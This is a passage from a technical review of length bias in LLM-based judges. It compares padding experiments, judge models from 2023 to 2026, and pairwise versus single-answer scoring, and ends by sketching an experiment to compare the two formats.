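Results for individual pairs were much less clear. The reported agreement rate for length was 71.9%, the lowest of the five features. This rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so only 14 of the 89 pairs had unanimous votes. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous on a quarter of the pairs, or about 22. Votes for a tie may explain some of the disagreement, but the majority vote on any one pair is weak evidence of which version was better.

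This affects miscalibration more than skew. A judge that picked the longer version at random in 33.7% of pairs would match the human skew rate, but its expected miscalibration would be about 45%. Skew is therefore the better measure of length bias here, and miscalibration mostly reflects how well the judge predicts a divided vote.

The edits also changed more than length. In the paper's example, the short text states that exercise "improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress". The long one adds jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol, and its prose is much stiffer. People may have disliked the style rather than the length, and the added details may have raised the reward models' scores.

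### Which claims need a human baseline

Some claims about length bias don't depend on which answers people prefer, so they can be tested without human votes. With checked edits, and repeated prompts to measure chance, an experimenter can show that padding changes a judge's verdicts, or that one judge changes more verdicts than another on the same pairs. If padding makes a judge choose an incorrect answer over a correct one, an answer key is enough to prove the mistake. The results of Li and colleagues are of this kind, if the planted errors are real and the other answers are sound.

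A study needs a human baseline if it claims that a judge gives length too much or too little weight. Open-ended questions have no answer key that determines how much detail is enough or how heavily repetition should count. To call a judge biased for marking down padding, a study needs evidence that human readers would not do the same, unless the prompt told the judge to ignore length.

The baseline also has to come from the same texts. People tended to choose the longer conversations in HH-RLHF but the shorter rewrites in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, so neither result establishes a general human preference for length. If an edit also changed the style or added facts, people and the judge still saw the same changes, so the comparison can show that the judge favors the longer versions more than people do, but not that length is the reason.

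Human votes may also be a flawed standard of quality. Chen and colleagues found that a simple program using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. They could not tell whether people had voted for these features or for qualities that correlated with them.

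## How the effect differs across judge models

A fair comparison of judges requires the same edited answers, prompt and effect-size measure for each. Lukassen and colleagues did this in October 2026, when they reran CALM's length test on seven LLM judges. Two of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were judges in the original study. The other five date from 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

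### Old and new judges on the same padded answers

Each judge compared 500 pairs of answers, once with CALM's padding on the worse answer and once with new padding on the better one. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both sets of padding from the same prompt. In one pair, the better answer explains in 41 words why a pen costs $1, and the worse answer gives the same calculation in 53 words of slang. Padding lengthens the better answer to 79 words and the worse one to 116 without changing the price either gives.

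The table gives the excess (changed verdicts beyond those that change by chance) per 100 verdicts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 [12, 19] | 7 [4, 10] |
| GPT-4o | 2 [0, 3] | 4 [2, 6] |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 [1, 5] | 19 [15, 22] |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 [0, 3] | 14 [11, 17] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 [0, 3] | 13 [10, 16] |
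| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 [−1, 1] | 10 [7, 13] |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 [−1, 2] | 17 [14, 21] |

Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole interval lies above 5 verdicts per 100. By that rule, only GPT-3.5 Turbo shows a length bias in CALM's original test. When the better answer is padded, all five 2026 judges count as biased and the two older ones do not.

The first column roughly reproduces the original CALM results, which were 10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2 for GPT-4o. The order of the answers may explain part of the increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This judge strongly favors whichever answer comes first, and the better answer always comes first in CALM's released data, so position bias would have counteracted the effect of the padding. Lukassen and colleagues put the better answer first in only half of the pairs.

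### Why padding the worse answer hides a penalty

The accuracies, meaning the share of verdicts for the better answer, give the direction of the changes:

| Judge | No padding | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
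| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it was padded, whether it was the better or the worse of the two. The 2026 judges penalized padding in either answer.

If a judge penalizes padding, the penalty can change a verdict only when the padded answer is the one the judge originally chose. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the better answer in 94% of the unedited pairs. CALM's original test padded the worse answer, so such a penalty could change at most 6 verdicts per 100. The reversed test padded the better answer, so the penalty could change up to 94.

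The few changes that the original test produces make the judge look better. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 94% to 98% because the padding counted against the wrong answer. When the better answer was padded instead, the same judge chose the worse answer in a quarter of the pairs. A researcher who saw only the first column of each table would miss this and conclude that the judge is almost unaffected by length and slightly more accurate when answers are long.

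The opposite error happens with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its accuracy increased by 9 points when the better answer was padded, but only because it prefers long answers and the padding made the better answer longer. Neither version of the test is sufficient on its own when it is unknown whether a judge prefers long or short answers.

GPT-4o was slightly less accurate in both tests because its verdicts moved a little towards padded worse answers and away from padded better ones, so it has no clear preference for longer or shorter answers. OpenAI is the only company with judges from both periods in this experiment. Padding the better answer raised that answer's share of verdicts by 9 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but lowered it by 4 points with GPT-4o and by 19 points with GPT-6.1 Sol. These results suggest a shift against longer answers, but three models are too few to establish that it applies to newer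 models in general. The companies do not publish the training data that might explain the change.

### What the newer judges may be penalizing

The prompt's instruction to ignore length may have contributed to the penalty by making judges overcorrect against long answers. This is a guess, because the test was not run without that instruction. The prompt also included an instruction to consider depth and level of detail, which should, if anything, have favored the longer answer.

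A more serious problem is that GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to write CALM's better answers clearly, and concise language was listed as part of clarity. Padding a better answer therefore removes some of the quality that made it better, so a judge may be right to switch to the other answer if the two were close before the padding.

The pen example is harder to excuse. The padded version of the better answer contains the tiresome phrases "interestingly enough" and "it can be firmly concluded", but many readers would still prefer it to an explanation that ends in "dude". Human choices on these pairs would help settle how large a penalty is reasonable, but Lukassen and colleagues did not collect any. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that human readers preferred shorter rewrites, but they used different texts.

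The judges also tend to fail on the same pairs. When padding the better answer changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it changed another's in 46% of cases, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. Some pairs may have been closer than others, so that a small penalty was enough to reverse the verdict, and some padding may have damaged the answer more. Under either explanation, the excess depends on CALM's particular texts as well as on the judge, so another set of answers could give noticeably different values.

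Hidden reasoning doesn't explain the differences among the five judges. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned at low effort before answering because their providers require it, and their excesses were 19 and 13. The other three had reasoning switched off, and their excesses ranged from 10 to 17. All five wrote a short explanation before their verdict.

### Judges that return only a probability

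Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. This makes them much cheaper than LLM judges. Most are LLMs fine-tuned for this purpose.

When the better answer was padded, three of the eight judges were biased, all against the padding: D1 (an excess of 14 per 100), Jev (9) and Kev (9). When the worse answer was padded, only Clef Flash was biased, with an excess of 10 per 100. Clef Flash behaved more like GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the padded answer's share of its verdicts rose by 6 points when the worse answer was padded and by 5 points when the better one was.

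Clef and Perplexity Decider are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, so they can be compared with Qwen3.8-27B used as an LLM judge. When the better answer was padded, Qwen3.8-27B had an excess of 10, Clef 6 and Perplexity Decider 2. A judge's length bias therefore depends on more than its base model. The fine-tuning, the request format or the missing explanation must have reduced the effect, but the experiment doesn't show which.

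Padding also shifted the probabilities in some cases where the verdict stayed the same. In 21% of the cases where padding the better answer left the verdict unchanged, that answer's probability still moved by more than 0.10. The figure was 12% when the worse answer was padded. Developers can ignore these shifts if they use only the verdicts, but not if they use the probabilities as scores.

In a variant of the test, the decision models answered a separate question for each criterion. Padding the worse answer raised its probability by 0.033 on level of detail and 0.021 on depth, and lowered it by 0.022 on relevance and 0.016 on accuracy. These averages over eight models are tiny, but their opposite directions mean that a judge with no overall reaction to padding may be rewarding apparent detail and penalizing wordiness.

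### Twenty-one judges with almost no correlation

Tests on a much larger panel of judges seem to contradict the October results. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each judge compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench in both orders. The highest length bias was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 of the 21 judges were below 0.005.

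Norman and colleagues define the bias as the Pearson correlation between the difference in length of the two answers and the judge's verdict. They did not edit the answers, so the correlation reflects both any length bias and the relation between length and quality in the data. If the longer MT-Bench answers are better on average, a judge that penalizes length could have a correlation near zero because the two effects cancel.

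It would be a strange coincidence if they cancelled almost perfectly in 21 different judges. The values are even smaller than sampling error would lead one to expect. With MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons and a true correlation of zero, the standard error is about

1/√2391 ≈ 0.02,

so an estimate of 0.02 in either direction would be unremarkable. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, which makes it less surprising that their estimates are close together. But every published value is positive, which suggests either absolute values or something in the calculation that pushes the result towards zero.

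One possible cause is the handling of the two answer orders. When the answers swap places, the length difference has to change sign too. If it did not, the verdicts from the two orders would largely cancel, and even a judge that always chose the longer answer would have a correlation near zero. The published definition doesn't specify this step, but the raw data could confirm or rule out this explanation.

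Norman and colleagues contrast their correlations with reports from 2023 that length and style accounted for 20 to 40% of the variance in verdicts. A correlation has to be squared to give a share of variance, so 20 to 40% corresponds to correlations between 0.45 and 0.63. The drop to 0.01 is therefore even larger than it looks. It is also harder to attribute to better judges alone, because GPT-4o and other models from 2024 have near-zero values as well.

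They warn that the result comes from one prompt and one definition and does not prove that length bias has disappeared. They still recommend that people who validate judges stop emphasizing length bias under standard pairwise prompts. The October results are a good reason not to follow that advice yet.

### Larger judges

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters and, separately, four successive versions of MiniMax's M2 model. Each comparison varied only, or almost only, one property of the judge. They tested length bias by adding the same harmless text to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult answer pairs.

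The bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are less biased but still biased. They don't define the measure, but it is probably the share of verdicts that changed. If so, a judge whose verdicts depended only on the padding would score near one half, as the smallest Qwen3 model did, whether it always picked the padded answer or always avoided it.

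Chance could also have changed some of the verdicts, and the study has no consistency rate for the padding test. Another of its experiments allows a rough estimate. Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same judge and measured ρ, the correlation between the errors. If the judge is right with probability *p*, two of its verdicts on the same pair differ with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ).

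For the Qwen3 judges, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972. The smallest of them was right on 46.3% of the pairs, so its verdicts should differ by chance in only 1 to 3% of cases, far too few to explain its reported effect of 0.547. For the MiniMax models, ρ was only 0.664 to 0.706. If they were right on, say, 85% of the pairs, 7 to 9% of their verdicts would differ by chance, which could be more than half of their reported effect of 0.13. These estimates are probably too high, because the repeated verdicts used a more random setting than the study's main tests, but the true effect of padding on the MiniMax models may still be well below the reported one.

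The comparison is also limited evidence about the effect of size, because the two published values come from different model families and there are no values for the larger Qwen3 models. Accuracy on LLMBar rose sharply from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and less regularly after that, so length bias may not fall steadily with size either. There is also no information about which answer was padded. If it was always the worse answer, a MiniMax judge that penalizes padding would have looked robust, as the 2026 judges did in CALM's original test.

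### Judges that reason before they answer

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared the same model, Qwen3-4B, with and without reasoning. It judged pairs of answers from RewardBench either directly or after writing out its reasoning. In pairs with a verifiable solution, another model had lengthened the worse answer. After this edit, the judge kept on average 73.9% of its verdicts without reasoning and 83.5% with it.

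The average combines two quite different categories. The table compares them with another test from the same paper, which added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about one assistant's volunteer work. This test is a rough control for verdicts that change after any change to the input.

| Verdicts kept by Qwen3-4B | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard chat questions, longer worse answer | 59.5% | 71.9% |
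| Hard chat questions, irrelevant sentence | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| Reasoning problems, longer worse answer | 88.3% | 95.1% |
| Reasoning problems, irrelevant sentence | 84.4% | 96.6% |

On the reasoning problems, lengthening an answer changed about as many verdicts as adding an irrelevant sentence did. On the hard chat questions, lengthening changed more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence did, by 25 per 100 without explicit reasoning and 17 per 100 with it. Explicit reasoning seems to have reduced the effect of length on the chat questions, but most of the effect remained. The comparison is imperfect because the length test used only verifiable pairs, while the irrelevant-sentence test may have included others.

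The paper describes these figures as consistency in its text but as accuracy in a caption. If they are accuracies, the conclusion could change. On unedited hard chat questions, the judge's accuracy was 60.1% without reasoning and 78.8% with it, so lengthening the worse answer would have reduced the judge's accuracy more when it used reasoning. Consistency is more likely, because the paper explains its bias tests in those terms.

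This design again lengthened only the worse answer, so a reasoning judge could have kept more of its verdicts because it ignores length, because it penalizes length, or because it recognizes the better answer more reliably. Better recognition would also explain why Soumik's step-by-step prompt instead raised four judges' preference for longer answers. Those pairs were meant to be equal in quality, so being better at detecting mistakes would have helped little. Reasoning may help a judge find errors without reducing its preference for the longer of two good answers.

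### Counting only the verdicts that were right at first

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* criticizes how CALM counts changed verdicts, because a judge that didn't understand the question may change its verdict after an edit for reasons that have little to do with bias. The paper's benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, therefore counts only cases in which the judge was right before the edit. The benchmark has 500 items, drawn from human preference data, for each of twelve biases. The paper tests eleven LLM judges and seven judges that output a score as reward models do.

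The results from Lukassen and colleagues show how much the choice of count can matter. When the better answer was padded, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed about 10 verdicts per 100 and its accuracy rose by 9 points, so nearly all the changes must have corrected wrong verdicts. A count restricted to initially correct verdicts would be close to zero. GPT-6.1 Sol changed about 20 verdicts per 100 and its accuracy fell by 19 points, so it got roughly one in five of its initially correct verdicts wrong. The restricted count would separate the two judges much more sharply than their excesses of 7 and 19 do.

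The restriction excludes corrections that happen by luck, but it also excludes real evidence of length bias, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9-point gain. That gain is a length bias even though it helped. The restricted count still needs a repeated prompt, because otherwise an erratic judge's random mistakes would count as bias.

JudgeBiasBench also defines length bias as a tendency to favor longer answers, and in its example the extra words are in the wrong answer. A judge like GPT-6.1 Sol, which penalizes padding, has no length bias under that definition. JudgeBiasBench reports that judges differ widely in their susceptibility to bias, but that finding covers all twelve biases together, so it doesn't establish how much judges differ on length.

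### Whether the definition, the edit or the judge explains a conflict

The near-zero correlations from Norman and colleagues conflict with almost every editing experiment, most likely because the studies define length bias differently. Llama 3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.0011 in the study by Norman and colleagues, but its signed bias score was +0.44 in Soumik's experiment, and it changed 34% of its verdicts when Li and colleagues padded the flawed answer. All three studies used the same model, so a difference between judges can't explain the conflict, although hosted models can change slightly over time.

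GPT-4o's results in CALM and in the test by Li and colleagues still differ greatly after the rerun, which again found an excess of only 2 per 100. No definition of bias would eliminate the difference, so it must come from the edit, the pairs or the prompt.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding, while the 2026 judges penalized it. This difference comes from the judges themselves, because they received the same texts and prompt, and Lukassen and colleagues counted their verdicts in the same way. It is the best evidence that the direction of the bias can differ between models, so averaging over judges would be misleading.

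It is less clear how the newer judges would behave in the harder test. In Li and colleagues' experiment, padding an answer that contained a planted mistake still changed 12% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 13% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Their successors may no longer have this bias, or they may penalize padding in answers to easy questions but still miss mistakes in long answers. Testing this would require running the 2026 judges on the same pairs, padding each answer in turn and repeating prompts to measure chance variation.

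### A direction for length inside the judge

All these tests infer a judge's bias from its verdicts. Another approach looks inside the model. As a language model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a property of the text can correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. If *h* is an activation and *v* is a direction of length 1, a standard way to remove the direction is

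*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*,

which leaves everything else in the activation as it was. In September 2026, researchers reported such a direction for answer length in LLM judges. Removing it moved the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11.

If a positive value means a preference for longer answers, the experiment shows that the preference depended on something encoded along that direction. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between activations and length, because removing the direction changed the verdicts. The negative value after the removal suggests that the removal overcorrected, or that it exposed a weaker penalty for length that the preference had outweighed.

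It doesn't show that the direction encodes only length. Long answers also tend to contain more detail and explanation, and removing a direction that includes these would change the verdicts too. A judge that can no longer tell good answers from bad ones might also show almost no bias, so researchers have to check its accuracy before and after removing the direction, as Fein and colleagues did when they applied a similar correction to reward models. The September result also concerns a preference for length, so the 2026 judges' penalty for padding may have a different source inside the model.

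## Pairwise choices compared with single-answer scores

CALM, its rerun by Lukassen and colleagues, and the planted-mistake test by Li and colleagues all used pairwise judging. A judge that scores one answer at a time might respond differently to the same padding.

A pairwise judge can compare the lengths of two answers and often has to pick a winner, so a slight preference for length can decide a close verdict. A pointwise judge scores one answer without another to compare it with. The answer's length relative to the question can still influence the judge, but the score is usually a whole number, so a small influence may not change it.

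### One shift, two different results

Suppose a judge internally gives each answer an unrounded score between 1 and 5, and padding raises this score by 0.10 in either format. In pairwise judging, the answer with the higher unrounded score wins. In pointwise judging, the judge reports the score rounded to the nearest whole number. The figures below are invented.

| Exact opinion of the rival | Exact opinion of the padded answer | Score of the padded answer | Pairwise winner |
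|---|---|---|---|
| 3.70 | 3.65, then 3.75 | 4, then 4 | Rival, then padded answer |
| 4.20 | 3.45, then 3.55 | 3, then 4 | Rival, then rival |

In the first row, the padding flips the pairwise verdict but leaves the score unchanged. In the second row, it changes the score but not the verdict, although the bias is 0.10 throughout. The number of changed verdicts and scores therefore depends on how close the answers were to a tie or a rounding boundary, as well as on the size of the bias.

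To compare the formats, researchers often convert scores into a preference for the higher-scoring answer. Reversals are especially rare when the scores are whole numbers. A losing answer is at least one point behind, and padding worth less than one point can raise its rounded score by at most one, so the padded answer can tie but not win. Even a bias of 0.9 points, which is very large on a five-point scale, would produce no reversals. The same bias could reverse a large share of the verdicts in pairwise judging.

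The average score is more informative than the number of reversals. If the judge's scores before rounding are spread evenly between whole numbers, a shift of 0.10 pushes one score in ten over a rounding boundary. Each of those scores rises by a full point, so the average still rises by 0.10. The average no longer reflects the shift accurately if the unrounded scores cluster far from the boundaries, or if many answers already have the top score.

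More flips in pairwise judging can mean that judges give length more weight when they compare answers, or that they give it the same weight in both formats but whole-number scores hide its effect.

### How often scores tie

LLM judges often give different answers the same score. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score the same 15,406 answers in several formats. Two answers picked at random had the same score 24 to 30% of the time on a scale from 1 to 5, and 10 to 14% of the time on a scale from 0 to 100. The longer scale reduced ties less than its 101 values would allow, because the judges used only 33 to 37 of them and mostly chose multiples of five. It was equivalent to a scale with 7 to 10 equally used levels, compared with 3 or 4 for the five-point scale.

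Weighting scores by the judge's token probabilities can remove most of these ties. If a judge gives a probability of 60% to the score 4 and 40% to the score 3, the weighted score is 3.6, and even a small shift in these probabilities changes it. Gondara and colleagues did not use weighted scores, but they note that weighting would make even a five-point scale nearly continuous.

Ties in single-answer scores also hide real differences in quality that pairwise choices can recover. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. It used only about 20 values when scoring from 0 to 100, but almost always picked a winner in the pairwise format, even though the prompt allowed a tie. Its pairwise choices were right 66.3% of the time when the quality gap was small and 94.1% when it was large. Since pairwise judging is sensitive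 to small differences in quality, it is presumably sensitive to small biases too.

Neither study edited answers for length, but they show that how often ties occur depends heavily on the format. A simple count of flips is therefore unreliable for comparing pairwise choices with single-answer scores.

### The Comparative Trap

Before these measurements, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Comparative Trap* that judges rely more on superficial qualities when they see two answers together. They used 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench to represent ordinary answers. Their adversarial set was 319 pairs from LLMBar in which the worse answer looks good but does not follow the instruction. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human label.

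| Judge | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Pairwise judging was better than single-answer scoring on ordinary answers and worse on adversarial ones. The gap on the adversarial set was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 points for GPT-4o, so it may be small or absent in current judges. The paper's figures for a fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, conflict. One table lists 61.44% as its pointwise accuracy on the adversarial pairs, and another lists the same number as its pairwise accuracy.

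Ties could explain part of the pointwise judges' poor results on ordinary answers, because these judges gave plain scores on MT-Bench and probability-weighted scores on LLMBar. But ties are not the whole explanation, since pairwise judging was still 4 to 12 points more accurate on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench, where the scores were weighted.

Jeong and colleagues also offer some evidence that seeing both answers at once makes judges less accurate on adversarial pairs. When GPT-3.5 Turbo assessed each answer in a separate prompt and then chose using both assessments, its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 54.2%. When it assessed each answer with both answers in the prompt, accuracy rose only to 37.6%. For GPT-4o, however, both methods reached 86.2%, barely above its ordinary pairwise accuracy.

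Little of this concerns length specifically, because nobody lengthened or shortened an answer. In one printed example that does involve length, the instruction was to give an example of artificial intelligence. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred a 55-word list of applications to a 39-word description of a robotic vacuum cleaner, and praised the list for its breadth. But the list also has more content, and it gives several examples instead of the one requested, so the mistake doesn't show a preference for length itself.

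AlpacaEval-Length, a RewardBench subset of 95 pairs, is the only part of the data named for length. On those pairs, all four judges were 6 to 8 points more accurate with pairwise judging than with single-answer scoring. If pairwise judging generally made length bias worse, these pairs would be a natural place to see it. But the answers are unedited, so the result is weak evidence in either direction.

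### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, came closer to the experiment needed because they edited fixed answers and had the same judges evaluate them in both formats. They tested three "distractor features", qualities that shouldn't affect the verdict: assertiveness, sycophancy (a flattering tone) and prolixity, which they define as greater verbosity and more complex vocabulary. They tested each feature separately, so the prolixity results don't include the effects of a deliberately added confident or flattering tone.

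On MT-Bench, the researchers first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to add one of the features, with instructions to leave facts, numbers and even mistakes unchanged. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted this as a flip. Pairwise judges saw the answers in both orders and could declare a tie. Pointwise judges scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers weighted the possible scores by their probabilities.

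Each cell gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped, first with pointwise and then with pairwise judging.

| Judge | Assertiveness | Prolixity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5, 33.3 | 8.0, 31.0 | 10.5, 34.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0, 42.5 | 12.0, 39.0 | 7.5, 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0, 41.0 | 9.0, 35.5 | 10.5, 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5, 25.5 | 8.0, 35.2 | 10.2, 36.0 |
| Average | 9.0, 35.5 | 9.25, 35.2 | 9.7, 34.9 |

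For prolixity, about 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with 9% of pointwise ones. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that pointwise judging is more robust. That is an advantage for anyone worried about a model winning comparisons through its style, but the difference in flip rates does not establish that pairwise judges have a larger length bias.

The prolixity prompt is a request for dense, sophisticated, expert-level language, with no mention of length. In a printed example, o3-mini turned "There were 15 people who got on the bus at the terminal" into a sentence about "the initial embarkation at the terminal". The rewrite lengthened the answer from 12 words to 20, but it also made the prose pompous. The sycophantic version of the same answer has 43 words, while the assertive version still has 12.

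The average flip rates for the three features are almost identical, although assertiveness should have caused fewer flips if length were the main cause. The flips may therefore have a cause common to all three rewrites. Many of the MT-Bench answers came from weak models such as Alpaca-13B, and o3-mini may have improved their prose whichever feature it was adding. The experiment did not include a neutral rewrite of the same answers, which would have tested this.

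This also means that the 39% flip rate for Llama 3.3 70B need not contradict the near-zero length correlation that Norman and colleagues found for the same model on MT-Bench, since the two studies measure largely different things. Because o3-mini rewrote only the losing answer, the flips can't show whether judges penalize wordiness. CALM's original test has the same limitation.

The flip counts also have the tie problem. In a second dataset, a program had verified that both answers to each question followed all the same formatting instructions. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of pairwise comparisons. Truly continuous scores for two different texts would seldom be identical, so either the judges put nearly all their probability on one number or the scores were rounded. The answers also did everything the prompt asked for,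 so many probably scored close to the maximum of 7.

Ties are the right verdict for such pairs, and Tripathi and colleagues reasonably count them in favor of pointwise judging. But a judge that gave every answer a 7 would also tie these pairs, even though it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Another of their tests partly answers this objection. The worse answer in each pair broke one to three formatting instructions, and an editing model made it more assertive. Pointwise judging still ranked the better answer higher about as often as before the edit, while pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions. The pointwise scores were therefore informative enough to reflect clear faults. However, this test used only assertiveness, as did the paper's demonstration that restyled answers can raise a model's position on a leaderboard, so neither result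 applies directly to length.

### Lengthening and shortening answers that a judge scores alone

The main evidence on pointwise judging of edited text is *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, March 2026), which describes software from the RAND Corporation that rewrites answers and checks whether a judge's scores stay correct. GPT-4o-mini made each answer longer by adding explanation, or shorter by compressing it, while keeping the same facts and intent. Gemini 3 Pro then verified the rewrites, and a human reviewer accepted them all without changes.

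The length test used three benchmarks, with about ten original answers from each. FORTRESS and HarmBench contain responses to dangerous or harmful requests, which the judge classifies as acceptable or not. Persuade contains essays by school students, which the judge scores from 1 to 6. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

The table gives the average share of verdicts that exactly matched the expected label. The unedited answers come from a test in which the judges received identical copies.

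| Benchmark | Possible verdicts | Unedited copies | Longer version | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 2 | 83.3% | 65.0% | 72.5% |
| HarmBench | 2 | 68.2% | 76.7% | Not reported |
| Persuade | 6 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 47.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that judges are more fragile when they assign scores on several levels. Agreement on Persuade was even lower for the unedited copies, so the low figures there don't show that length is the cause. An exact match is also harder on Persuade's six-point scale, where random guessing would match one label in six, compared with half the labels on the other two benchmarks.

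Lengthening the answers lowered agreement on FORTRESS by 18 points, or about seven of the 40 verdicts that four judges gave on ten answers. Added explanation could also make a borderline response more dangerous or more clearly harmless, so the original label might no longer be correct. Agreement rose on HarmBench, so the two benchmarks with binary verdicts provide no consistent evidence of length bias.

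For Persuade, the paper also reports how far each judge's scores were from the expected ones, on average.

| Judge | Unedited copies | Longer version | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9 points | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The errors grew for Claude and Gemini and shrank for the other two judges. Each judge's errors were almost the same size for the longer and shorter versions, which has at least two possible explanations. A judge biased toward length would score the longer version too high and the shorter one too low by about the same amount. But GPT-4o-mini may also have corrected the students' spelling and grammar in both versions, in which case both would deserve higher scores and the errors would again be similar. The direction of the errors would distinguish these explanations,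 but the published figures give only their size.

Another difficulty is that the result depends on which score is used as the reference. Suppose an essay's expected score is 4, and a judge gives the original a 3 and the longer version a 4. The edit has changed the judge's score, which would lower a robustness rate, but the second score counts as a success in the test because it matches the expected score.

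*Judging the Judges* also tested two of these judges and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred longer answers in pairwise judging, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Gemini's preference does not necessarily explain its larger errors on edited essays, because those errors were just as large for shortened essays. The two studies also used different answers, edits and measures.

### The same edits in both formats, but in speech

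The closest match to a full comparison is a study of spoken answers. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models that judge the quality of speech recordings. They lengthened the recordings by adding silence at both ends, and had four judges evaluate the same recordings using both pairwise choices and single-answer scores.

A judge called UniSRM gave almost the same scores to original recordings and copies padded with silence, but in pairwise judging it strongly preferred the originals. Counting a tie as half a win, the padded recording won 25% of the time with half a second of silence at each end, and 7% with a full second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, scored recordings with half a second of padding 0.59 points higher than the originals on a scale from 1 to 10, but showed no clear preference in pairwise judging, where it often declared a tie. Either method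 can therefore miss a bias that the other detects.

Huo and colleagues also compared spoken versions of Wikipedia sentences with shorter paraphrases that kept the meaning. Five pairwise judges chose the longer sentence 71% of the time on average, while pointwise scores showed no consistent preference. Repeating the short sentence or adding silence to it did not make the pairwise judges prefer it, so they seem to have favored richer wording rather than duration. Telling one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to ignore length only reduced how often it chose the longer sentence from 70.1% to 69.5%.

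These results may not hold for text, since silence differs from a redundant sentence. They are also on different scales, so a rise of 0.59 points can't be compared directly with a win rate of 51%.

### An experiment that could compare the formats

No published study appears to use the same length edits, answers and judges in both formats and report the effect on a common scale. An experiment that does this could start with pairs of answers to questions with known solutions. In some pairs both answers would be correct, and in others one would contain a planted mistake. The experimenter would lengthen each answer in turn with checked padding and, in a separate condition, shorten it by removing redundancy, while leaving the other answer unchanged.

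Each judge would score every version of an answer alone and compare it with the competing answer in both orders, using the same criteria for scoring and comparison. Repeating the unedited prompts would measure chance variation, as Lukassen and colleagues do to calculate the excess. The experimenter would record the probability of each score or choice, or estimate it from repeated verdicts, so that small shifts can be detected. Most unedited answers should score near the middle of the scale, so that edits can raise or lower their scores.

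A planted mistake could provide the common scale. In each format, the experimenter would calculate

relative weight of length = size of the shift caused by padding / size of the shift caused by a mistake.

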